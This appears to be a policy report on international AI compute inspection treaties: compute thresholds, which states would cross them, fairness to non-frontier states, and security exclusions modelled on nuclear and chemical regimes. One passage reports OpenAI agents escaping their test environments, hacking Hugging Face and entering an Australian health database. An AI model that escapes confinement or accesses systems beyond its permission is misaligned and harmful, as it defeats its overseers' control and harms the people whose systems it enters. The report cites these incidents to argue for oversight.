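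### How many states at each threshold?

An H100 working in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. Dividing a training threshold by that figure gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in 90 days. The prices are based on the cost of an H100 in 2025.

Nobody appears to publish a count of how many states would cross these thresholds. The table therefore combines Oxford's two published counts with a count of the sites listed above. The last column is a rough estimate that allows for gaps in the data.

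| Threshold | Chips needed | Price of the chips | States with evidence of crossing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 17 | $0.5 million | 33 (published) | 60 to 100 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 325 | $10 million | 24 (published) | 25 to 45 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,250 | $100 million | 7 (from the sites above) | 12 to 25 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 | $1 billion | 3 (from the sites above) | 5 to 12 |

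The first estimate is the least certain. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so three servers would pass the lowest threshold. A bank, ministry or university in most middle-income countries could afford three servers, and few would announce the purchase. The Oxford study's 24 countries are a reasonable minimum for 10²⁴ FLOP. The study did not count chips, but a cloud company that offers training hardware is likely to install at least a few hundred.

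The seven states above the 10²⁵ threshold are those in the earlier table except the United Arab Emirates. Only the United States, China and Malaysia are above 10²⁶, and the Emirates will join them when the first phase of Stargate UAE opens. China would probably stay above 10²⁶ even if only its Horinger site is counted. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and if Horinger were smaller than estimated by that factor, it would still have about 58,000 H100-equivalents.

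Uncertainty about Europe accounts for much of the upper end of the range. If Europe had 5% of the world's compute, it would have about a million H100-equivalents, enough for 30 clusters of 32,500. A cluster of that size built with the chips planned for Abu Dhabi would need only about 26 MW, well below the size at which Epoch AI's survey becomes reliable. Several European states may therefore be above the threshold without appearing in the data.

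Which thresholds are crossed also depends on the assumptions about chip performance. In 8-bit format at 50% utilisation, a chip does 2.5 times as much work as under the first set of assumptions, so the cluster needed for 10²⁶ FLOP falls from 32,500 chips to 13,000. Germany would then cross that threshold with JUPITER, and Cedar's university, with its 200 H100-equivalents, would cross the 10²⁴ threshold, without either buying more chips.

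A single site may also contain several clusters, because Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. If the Malaysian site were ten separate clusters, each might hold about 22,500 H100-equivalents, and Malaysia would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold unless the agreement counted them together.

### Territory, owner or developer

All these counts assign chips to the state where they are located. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, discusses this approach, in which a state's power over AI comes from hosting the compute. Assigning chips to their owners' home states would remove most host states from the count. In Oxford's data, the list would shrink from 33 countries to the United States, China and the few European states whose companies run the remaining six regions.

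Ownership of AI chips is very concentrated. Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If China has about 10% of the total, Google has more than twice as much as all of China. But Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Owners* that its figures do not show where the chips are or who uses them, and the figures for Chinese owners exclude smuggled chips.

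Attributing compute by developer puts the fewest states above the highest thresholds. Poleg's chart, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, more states qualify, with at least five developer states in all. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for China's DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, from the American company OpenAI. Two more countries qualify if training compute is estimated at six operations per parameter per training token. Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, has 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EXAONE 3.5, from South Korea's LG, has 32 billion parameters and 6.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. France almost certainly qualifies too because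 of Mistral, though the company does not usually publish its compute totals.

A threshold of 10²⁵ would probably cover three states: the United States, China and France. At 10²⁶, only the United States is certain to be covered. The first model known to have passed that level was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Chinese developers have probably passed it since, but few disclose enough to confirm this.

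These numbers depend on how the agreement defines a developer's country. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns a model to the country where its main organisation is located, whereas Poleg divides a multinational model equally between the countries involved. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. If the agreement used the developer's headquarters, DeepMind's largest Gemini models could make the United Kingdom a frontier state, although the country's best-known public AI machine has fewer than 6,000 chips.

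### Stargate UAE

The Stargate project in Abu Dhabi shows why it matters whether a threshold counts computing power by location, owner or user. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the data centre is on Emirati territory, the chips probably belong to the Emirati company G42, and OpenAI will use the computing power. Epoch AI projects 253,000 H100-equivalents and 200 MW in December 2026, then about 2 million H100-equivalents and 1,000 MW by January 2028.

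At 40% utilisation, the first phase could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days, and the full site in about a day and a half.

If the duty follows territory, the United Arab Emirates crosses every threshold in the table when the first phase opens. Under an ownership rule, it also has the duty if G42 owns the chips, but Epoch AI notes that the reported export agreements may let Oracle buy some of them, and Oracle's chips would count towards the United States. A developer rule would count the whole project towards the United States. A list naming only the United States and China would give inspectors no right to enter the site under any of these rules.

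It is unclear whether Stargate's first phase will open on time. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows two partly built data halls. In the war since then, Iranian drones have hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The article also reports that the first 200 MW was almost finished in October, and that an executive at a state AI company said work on Stargate had never stopped.

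The later phases may differ considerably from the original design. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported in September, citing Reuters, that the country was replacing the single large campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The purpose is protection from attack, but the change could also put the sites below a cluster threshold. If the Emirates divided 2 million H100-equivalents evenly among 21 unconnected sites, none would reach 100,000. Dividing them among 63 would keep every site below 32,500. A state-wide threshold would avoid this problem because it would count all the sites together.

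Chip supply is another limit. The reported agreements allow the Emirates 100,000 of the best Nvidia chips a year. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's GB200 does, that is enough for the first phase but not for 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. The Emirates would need much faster chips or a larger allowance. They would also need enough power for the planned campus, which at full capacity could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

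### How close a threshold comes to a list

An agreement that named only the United States and China would cover about 82% of the world's AI compute. Some very high thresholds would cover the same two states. A rule for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would do so if Chinese companies have passed that level. A state-wide threshold of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would also do so, because China had about 2 million at the end of 2025 and a third state would have needed more than 40% of all the chips outside the two countries to reach the threshold.

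On the available data, drafters could not rely on a threshold for single sites to select only the two frontier states. A threshold low enough to include Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would also include the Malaysian site and, once it opens, Stargate UAE. Raising it to 700,000 would leave only American sites. China may, however, have larger data centres that nobody outside the country has identified.

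At the lowest threshold, inspectors would have duties in dozens of countries that could do little frontier AI development. Suppose 80 states each had ten clusters just above 16 H100-equivalents. Together they would own about 13,600 chips across 800 sites, less than half the number a developer needs to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The reasons for including these states are that future algorithms may need fewer chips and that someone could combine small clusters into a large one.

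The two designs differ most in the number of states they cover at 16 H100-equivalents. The difference is more serious at around 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, because the few extra states there, which already include Malaysia, have sites large enough for frontier training.

### Who crosses next

Planned construction would bring several more states to this level by the end of 2028. Except for Stargate UAE, the projects below come from Epoch AI's cluster database, which gives rough estimates of most of their capacities based on planned power.

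| State | Project | Planned H100-equivalents | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | 2 million | January 2028 |
| India | Reliance, Jamnagar | 1.1 million | 2027 |
| France | Fluidstack campus | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| South Korea | 3 GW cluster | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, Neom, first phase | 510,000 | 2028 |

If all five opened, the number of states with evidence of crossing 10²⁶ would rise from three to eight. Norway could be the ninth, since OpenAI plans a site there with an initial capacity of 230 MW, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker*. To cross the threshold, the United Kingdom and Japan would each need a cluster five or six times the size of the public machines in the earlier table.

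Some of these projects will probably be late or smaller than planned. The database dates from September 2025, and a data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is already more than a year behind schedule. But even a tenth of each project's planned capacity would exceed the threshold of 32,500 H100-equivalents.

The 2 million H100-equivalents planned for Abu Dhabi would match China's stock at the end of 2025. China will have more by 2028, but perhaps a smaller share of the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Europe's share of the world total may rise to 8% in 2028, according to Europe 2031.

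Drafters could try to limit the number of states covered by raising the threshold as the largest sites grow. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A threshold fixed at a tenth of the record would be about 147,500 H100-equivalents now and, if the trend continued, about 590,000 in January 2028. The planned Emirati, Indian, French and South Korean sites would still cross it, but Saudi Arabia's first phase would not. Neither would China's Horinger site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 141,000 by then, so an agreement using this threshold might have to name China separately to be sure of including it.

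A fixed training threshold would soon cover many more models. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developer states should grow more slowly, because foreign companies will use much of the new computing capacity. France is the most likely newcomer, since Epoch AI lists the French company Mistral as the user of the planned Fluidstack campus.

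## Which design could non-frontier states accept as fair?

An agreement that sends inspectors into data centres in Malaysia, India or the United Arab Emirates has to offer terms that those governments can defend at home. A high threshold that applies everywhere probably has the best chance, because it singles out no state and few small states would exceed it. The same threshold could look unfair, though, if the agreement also capped training, offered no help with costs and gave the United States and China a power of approval.

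### Three meanings of "non-discriminatory"

A government that asks for a non-discriminatory agreement may want the same rule for every state, a similar burden for every state, or differences in treatment that match differences in risk. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| Inspectors visit | Same rule? | Similar burden? | Matches the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes | No, small sites pay far more per chip | Partly, since most of these sites could not train a frontier model |
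| Any cluster above 32,500 H100-equivalents | Yes | Roughly, among states that have one | Mostly, while dangerous training needs large clusters |
| Only the United States and China | No | No, two states carry all of it | Mostly, while dangerous training stays there |
| Everyone except those two (the NPT pattern) | No | No, the two largest carry none | No |

A threshold formally applies the same rule to every state, but drafters can choose the number with particular states in mind. At the end of 2025, a state-wide threshold of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have had the same effect as naming two states. Drafters could also set the number just above what an ally owns. A sceptical government might ask how the number relates to the size of a dangerous training run, and whether the drafters would keep it if an ally crossed it.

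The same rule can also burden states very unequally. Suppose that keeping a chip register, filing updates and escorting inspectors costs $500,000 a year at even a small covered site, and $5 million at Birch's much larger one. Cedar would pay $2,500 a year for each of its 200 H100-equivalents, and Birch would pay $50 for each of its 100,000. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, Cedar would spend 8% of the value of its chips every year, and Birch 0.16%. These costs are invented, but any fixed cost falls hardest on the owner with the fewest chips. A small government may also have only a few officials who understand data centres.

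Risk can justify treating states differently. Cedar's government would hardly complain if inspectors spent months in Alder and never came to Cedar. But the difference in treatment should last only as long as the difference in risk, and the NPT's fixed 1967 cutoff does not meet that condition. Governments also disagree about what the risk is. If they mainly fear accidents with leading companies' current systems, inspectors can ignore Cedar for a long time, but if they fear a secret attempt to build superintelligence, even Cedar's cluster may matter once better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

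### Equal terms for newcomers

The best argument for a threshold is that it does not permanently divide states into those with inspection duties and those without. Any state that builds a cluster above the threshold takes on the same duties as the United States.

The choice of design matters to governments that hope to reach the frontier. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of countries outside the United States and China could pool their compute and produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside those two.

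Under a threshold, inspectors would visit this group's cluster on the same terms as OpenAI's, and the group would know those terms before it ordered any chips. If the agreement named two states instead, the group would escape inspection at first. But the named states would then have a strong reason to change the list or restrict the group's chip supply, and the group could not predict what they would demand.

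### Would a cap freeze the present order?

The argument about newcomers holds for a duty to admit inspectors, but it is much weaker for a cap on training, because the leading states already have models that exceed the cap.

Under the MIRI drafts, xAI could keep using Grok-3, which took at least 100 times as much compute as the cap would allow for a new model. A newcomer that obeyed the cap would need a little over four years to match a model of that size if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or about two and a half years if they became six times as efficient. But the same drafts restrict research into better algorithms, and the better those restrictions worked, the longer the newcomer would stay behind. A government could reasonably conclude that the drafts effectively divide states into permanent classes.

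Scher and colleagues, by contrast, list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the leaders would keep an advantage over everybody else in the meantime but give up the models they were about to train, which may be worth far more than the ones they have. A government that believes the next models could be catastrophic may accept that trade, while one that doubts the danger will see mainly the leaders' advantage.

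Publicly released models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, narrow the gap somewhat. But a newcomer that relies on downloads has no say in which languages or subjects the developer emphasised, and no right to the next release.

The usual reply to the complaint about freezing is benefit-sharing. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions available if these inducements fail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that trusted verification could make it easier to share AI technology and distribute its benefits more fairly. Neither source specifies how much would be shared, and without that detail the promise would resemble the NPT's promise of disarmament.

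An agreement could be more precise about how much compute to share. The United States and China have about 16.4 million H100-equivalents between them. If they reserved 1% for the roughly 150 countries with almost no access to training compute, each country would get about 1,100 H100-equivalents. That is more than five times what Cedar has, and enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 27 days. The chips could stay in data centres that inspectors already visit, so the scheme would create no new sites to check. Inspectors could also confirm that the compute had reached the countries entitled to it.

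The drawback is that states would depend on a host that could cut off the service in a dispute. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned in September 2026 that poor governance could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Sharing finished models raises a different problem, since a model too dangerous for new developers to train may also be too dangerous to distribute widely.

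### Who pays, and who approves?

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to spare small administrations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends that reporting cover only large training runs at first, to avoid unduly burdening smaller entities. It also notes that verification devices built into the hardware would not depend on the size of an auditor's staff. Experts disagree about whether such devices could work between rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

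If drafters insist on a low threshold, they could have the largest owners pay for it. A levy of $10 a year on each H100-equivalent would raise about $200 million worldwide. Alder would contribute $20 million, Birch $1 million and Cedar $2,000. Paying $500,000 to one small site in each of 80 states would use a fifth of the money. States receive less help under nuclear safeguards. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a member state generally bears its own expenses, and the agency reimburses only extraordinary costs that result from the agency's requests and that it agreed in advance to cover.

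Brazil's government could accept inspection above a threshold and still object to the approval rule in the 2025 MIRI draft, refusing to let American and Chinese inspectors approve its universities' training runs. Money would not remove that objection. A fairer version of the rule might let the inspectorate's own staff approve runs against published criteria, with a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

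### Inspecting only the frontier states

A small state might prefer an agreement that sends inspectors only to the frontier states. Since the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute and train nearly all the frontier models, inspecting those two would cover most of the risk with little burden on other states. It would also place inspection duties on the strongest states, reversing the feature of the NPT that critics dislike most.

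Australia has a practical reason to want American developers inspected. On 23 September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The agent had entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

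Australia has no treaty right to examine how OpenAI trains its agents, tests them or keeps them away from outside networks. Australian regulators can investigate what happened on Australian systems, but most of the people, code and records that would explain the agent's behaviour are at OpenAI, so inspecting Australian data centres would not have helped.

Counting chips in American data centers would not have helped much either. A complete register of OpenAI's hardware would show that the company could train a powerful model, but not that one of its agents was about to enter someone else's database. To reduce that risk, inspectors would have to check how the company confines its agents during training and tests, and the company would have to report incidents promptly to the governments affected. A compute threshold could identify which companies have these duties.

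The breach is therefore a good argument for inspecting frontier developers, but a weaker one for inspecting only frontier states. OpenAI would cross any of the thresholds discussed so far, while inspections limited to two named states would not cover an agent that OpenAI ran in Abu Dhabi.

Training could move abroad to avoid inspection, since a developer would need less than 1% of the chips outside the two listed states to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Birch might welcome the business, but its neighbours could fairly complain that it was profiting from a gap in an agreement meant to protect them. The exemption also might not last, because once enough training had moved, the listed states would press Birch to admit inspectors. By then its economy might depend on the data centres.

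The listed states could try to prevent this by reporting their companies' foreign training runs or by refusing to export chips to places without inspections. But an export rule would make the list much less attractive to Birch, which would have to accept inspectors or lose its chip supply under rules it had no part in writing.

States left off the list could lose any say. If the United States and China inspected each other under a bilateral agreement, Australia might never see the results. It could not ask for a visit to a Californian company or object if the two governments agreed to overlook an incident. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that a technology that will affect every state needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026)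 includes her remarks alongside those of ten other governments.

Drafters could meet Mottley's point without sending inspectors to Barbados. Every state could join the agreement, receive the inspection reports and request a challenge inspection, while only the frontier states would have to admit routine visits. Non-frontier states would probably like having these rights with little burden, but frontier states would have less reason to sign.

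### What governments have asked for

The Center on International Cooperation reported that 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Non-frontier governments have spoken mostly about access to the technology and a place in making the rules, and very little about inspection.

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China as well as Brazil, India and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance. They affirmed the right of all countries to develop and use AI, and wanted global governance to have the UN at its core and respect sovereignty. They opposed technical standards that act as barriers to developing economies, and warned that artificial general intelligence could worsen inequality if a few actors controlled it. They supported independent audits to deal with biased AI systems, but did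 not mention international inspection of compute or training. The statement also does not cover military AI, which an inspection agreement would almost certainly have to cover.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 also avoids inspection. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including the United States and China. They took note of several voluntary schemes for sharing AI resources and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. Perhaps so many governments could agree on the text because it required so little of them. Their endorsement is not evidence of whether they would accept inspectors.

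Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, the divide in computing power and skills, human rights, and the need for cooperation. They stressed building "capacity, not access alone", as quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The 1% scheme would only partly meet that standard, since a country can rent time on foreign chips for years without learning to run a data centre.

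The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only kind of contributor to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The contributors chose to take part, so this is not a representative survey, but it suggests that drafters who offer other governments only safety may not be offering what those governments want most. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, similarly asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

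An appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 is much closer to the subject. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that have got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. It asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory tests before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

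Twenty-two leaders endorsed the appeal, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Australia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, which hosts the Stargate project. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China or Britain among the signatories.

The appeal favours a trigger based on activity, since it names no states, but it leaves the important choices open. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so somebody has to test the model to know whether it has crossed it. Crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting, but not necessarily to an inspection. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A government that endorsed the appeal to have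 OpenAI inspected may not have considered that such a body could also visit its own data centres.

Some speeches at the General Assembly suggest that countries such as India would resist a low compute cap. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem with its own models. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to reconcile with that, but inspection above a high threshold might not be. India had earlier told the Security Council that nobody should restrict access to technology for development, according to its Permanent Mission to the UN.

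Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He would presumably examine the clauses on chip exports and approvals closely. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to government control over AI innovation in general, so he might oppose inspection duties whether they applied to named states or to any state above a threshold.

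African governments hold different positions. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia", while the presidents of South Africa and Kenya backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in shaping the rules and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo did the same with its cobalt. Its foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping.

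Wagner objects to how governments make the rules, and that objection could apply to either design. She might object more to a threshold that American and Chinese officials chose in private than to a list of named states that every UN member had negotiated.

### Would states refuse an unequal offer?

There is little direct evidence on how governments or voters would judge unequal AI inspections, but experiments in economics offer a rough guide. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People reject offers of less than a fifth about half the time, even though accepting would make them richer. Some governments might likewise turn down an AI agreement that improved their security if its terms seemed insulting.

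But the players are individuals who usually split small sums with strangers, whereas governments live with the consequences for years. Almost every state has accepted the NPT's unequal terms, and most Annex I countries accepted emission limits under Kyoto even though China and India had none.

Refusal also hurts the other side much less in a treaty than in the game. If Cedar refused the agreement, Alder would lose almost nothing. If Birch refused, developers could move large training runs there, so Alder has good reason to offer Birch chips, money or better terms. States with large data centres can therefore bargain for terms that the poorest states cannot get alone, because they have no compute to withhold.

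Smaller states would have more influence if they negotiated together, as they often do at the UN through the G77, a large bloc of developing countries. Neither the G77 nor the African Union seems to have taken a public position on which states should admit AI inspectors.

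## What security exclusions would frontier states demand?

A state that accepts inspection in principle may still want to keep foreign inspectors away from some data centres, or from some of what happens inside them. Frontier states have the strongest reasons to ask for this, because they train the most valuable models and may also use some of the same chips for military or intelligence work.

Inspectors checking whether a training run in Alder stayed below a limit might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected, how heavily they were used and what code they ran. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. An inspector with too much access to the machines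 might even copy a model's weights, the parameters set during training. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Missile silos were relatively easy to inspect because they are large, fixed and distinct from civilian buildings. Biotechnology is much harder to inspect because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. Daley places AI clusters between the two. Outsiders can see the building and its power supply, but not whether the chips are training a chatbot or analysing intercepted messages.

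How much a state loses by admitting inspectors depends partly on what its rivals already know. Harack and colleagues observe that an inspection gives away nothing new if rivals' spies have already discovered everything it might reveal. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, kept obstructing UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspections revealed about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

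An agreement could exclude sensitive sites altogether, admit inspectors under limits, or use technology that reports only whether the host kept a rule.

### Leaving sites out

Neither frontier government has published the exclusions it would want in an AI agreement, so the best guide is what the United States obtained for its nuclear sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that both US safeguards agreements with the IAEA contain a national-security exclusion, which lets a state keep certain sites or activities outside inspection.

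The national-security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol is broad. It covers activities of "direct national security significance" and any locations or information associated with them, according to the State Department's analysis of the protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). The United States has sole discretion over when to use the exclusion, and the department whose secrets are at stake decides. The exclusion can even apply to some activities at civilian nuclear sites. Where the United States lets inspectors in, it may still restrict their access for national-security reasons, a right that non-nuclear-weapon states do not have.

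Other governments could tolerate this exclusion because the NPT does not require the United States to accept safeguards at all. Washington offered them to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspection would not put their industries at a disadvantage, and the protocol contains no disarmament commitments that the United States could breach at an excluded site. If an AI agreement limited frontier training, however, a breach might take place at the excluded site.

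Existing AI rules also leave out security work. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, and it leaves national defence out of its scope. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If an inspection agreement exempted only clusters used exclusively for those purposes, a cluster that served both a company and an army would stay open to inspectors. A broader exemption might let a company put its whole data centre off limits by accepting one defence contract.

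### What an exclusion does to each design

If an agreement with an activity-based inspection duty let Alder exempt any cluster by labelling it military, Alder could apply the label to 500,000 of its 2 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days without inspection. The threshold would still be the same for every state, but Alder would have used the label to regain an exemption that the activity-based duty was meant to remove.

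Birch formally has the same right but could use it much less, because most of its 100,000 H100-equivalents are leased to an Alder company and calling them military would be hard to defend. An open-ended exclusion therefore favours states with large armed forces and intelligence services, and in practice the frontier states most of all.

If Alder's army rented chips in Birch, Alder might also press Birch to exclude the building from inspection, even though Birch would have no secrets of its own inside. The agreement would have to specify which of the two states can claim the exclusion and whose allowance it counts against.

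If an agreement inspected only the United States and China, their exclusions would be roughly reciprocal, so neither could complain much about unfairness. But inspectors would have no other states to inspect, so if both countries moved their largest training runs into excluded military data centres, only unimportant sites would be left to check. If an agreement instead followed the NPT and exempted the frontier states from the start, they would need exclusions only for whatever they volunteered for inspection.

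### Limits on an exclusion

Drafters could cap the computing capacity that each state may exclude. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a state's hardware, and conclude that whether the uncovered 20% is tolerable depends on the agreement's purpose. An exclusion of that size could undermine a limit on frontier training.

| Excluded capacity | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to train an equally capable model two years later |
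|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 293 days | 33 days |
| 100,000 (5% of Alder's chips) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 400,000 (20% of Alder's chips) | 7 days | 20 hours |

The last column assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A percentage cap lets the largest owner hide the most chips, so 5% would be 100,000 H100-equivalents for Alder but only 5,000 for Birch. A fixed cap of 10,000 would be fairer and safer, though drafters would have to keep lowering it. Under the MIRI drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even 10,000 would be far too many, because that many chips could complete a forbidden run in about three days.

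Inspectors would also need to know that a state had not exceeded its cap. They could subtract the chips they had counted at open sites from the total the state had bought or made. For a cap of 10,000, that total would have to be far more accurate than current estimates of the chips smuggled into China.

A second limit would require the state to declare how many chips an excluded site has, while inspectors stayed outside. This would require more disclosure than the American nuclear exclusion, which leaves material undeclared as well as uninspected. Outsiders could also check the declared number against the site's power use. If the state declared 10,000 H100s at a site that drew 50 megawatts, about five times what those chips need, it would have to explain the difference. However, outsiders couldn't tell what the chips were computing, and armed forces may object to disclosing the location at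 all, because an enemy could use it for targeting.

Equal exclusions for all parties would remove the most obvious discrimination, since Birch could protect its army's chips on the same terms as Alder. But a fixed exclusion of 10,000 would also let Cedar withhold its entire university cluster. It would work much like a higher threshold, which might suit Cedar and defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Allies could also combine their allowances. Ten states with 10,000 each could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month if they could link their sites efficiently or ship all the chips to one of them. Counting excluded chips against the allowances of both the state that hosts them and the state that uses them would make it harder to gather the chips at one site.

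Governments can reduce the need for security exclusions before any negotiation by keeping AI data centres away from weapons sites and other secret facilities, as Harack and colleagues recommend. A building that contains only the chips under inspection is much easier to open to inspectors.

### Letting inspectors in under limits

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection at any facility on another member's territory, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Military bases are not exempt, but the host may use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

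The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out a procedure for inspections requested by another state. The requesting state marks the site on a map, and the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. No inspector may be a national of either state. The two sides may dispute the site's boundary, and vehicles leaving the site are recorded in the meantime. After a briefing, the inspectors write a plan and negotiate with the host over which rooms they will enter and what they will do there.

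The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the contents. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a particular area.

In return, the chemical rules require the host to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect national security to conceal a breach. Under the American nuclear exclusion, the host can claim secrecy without having to offer inspectors any alternative.

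Some of these methods would suit a data centre. Inspectors could choose server halls at random while the host covered unrelated customers' equipment. If a forbidden run used five of 20 halls and the inspectors picked five, they would have an 81% chance of entering at least one hall used for the run. If the run used only one hall, the chance would fall to 25%. The inspectors would still need a way to recognise the run once inside.

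Other chemical inspection rules would fail at a data centre. Covering computers and logging them off reasonably protects secrets at a chemical plant, but it would hide the evidence there. The annex also exempts people and their private cars from inspection as they leave, so someone could carry a trained model out in a pocket.

The host may also delay access to an undeclared site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. In that time Birch's chips could complete about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or the operator could stop a run and falsify the logs. The MIRI drafts set a tighter limit of 24 hours, but even then the logs would be convincing only if a device that the host could not alter had been recording them before anyone asked for a visit.

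There is little experience of how a determined government would behave. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, yet Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called requesting a challenge inspection "uncharted territory".

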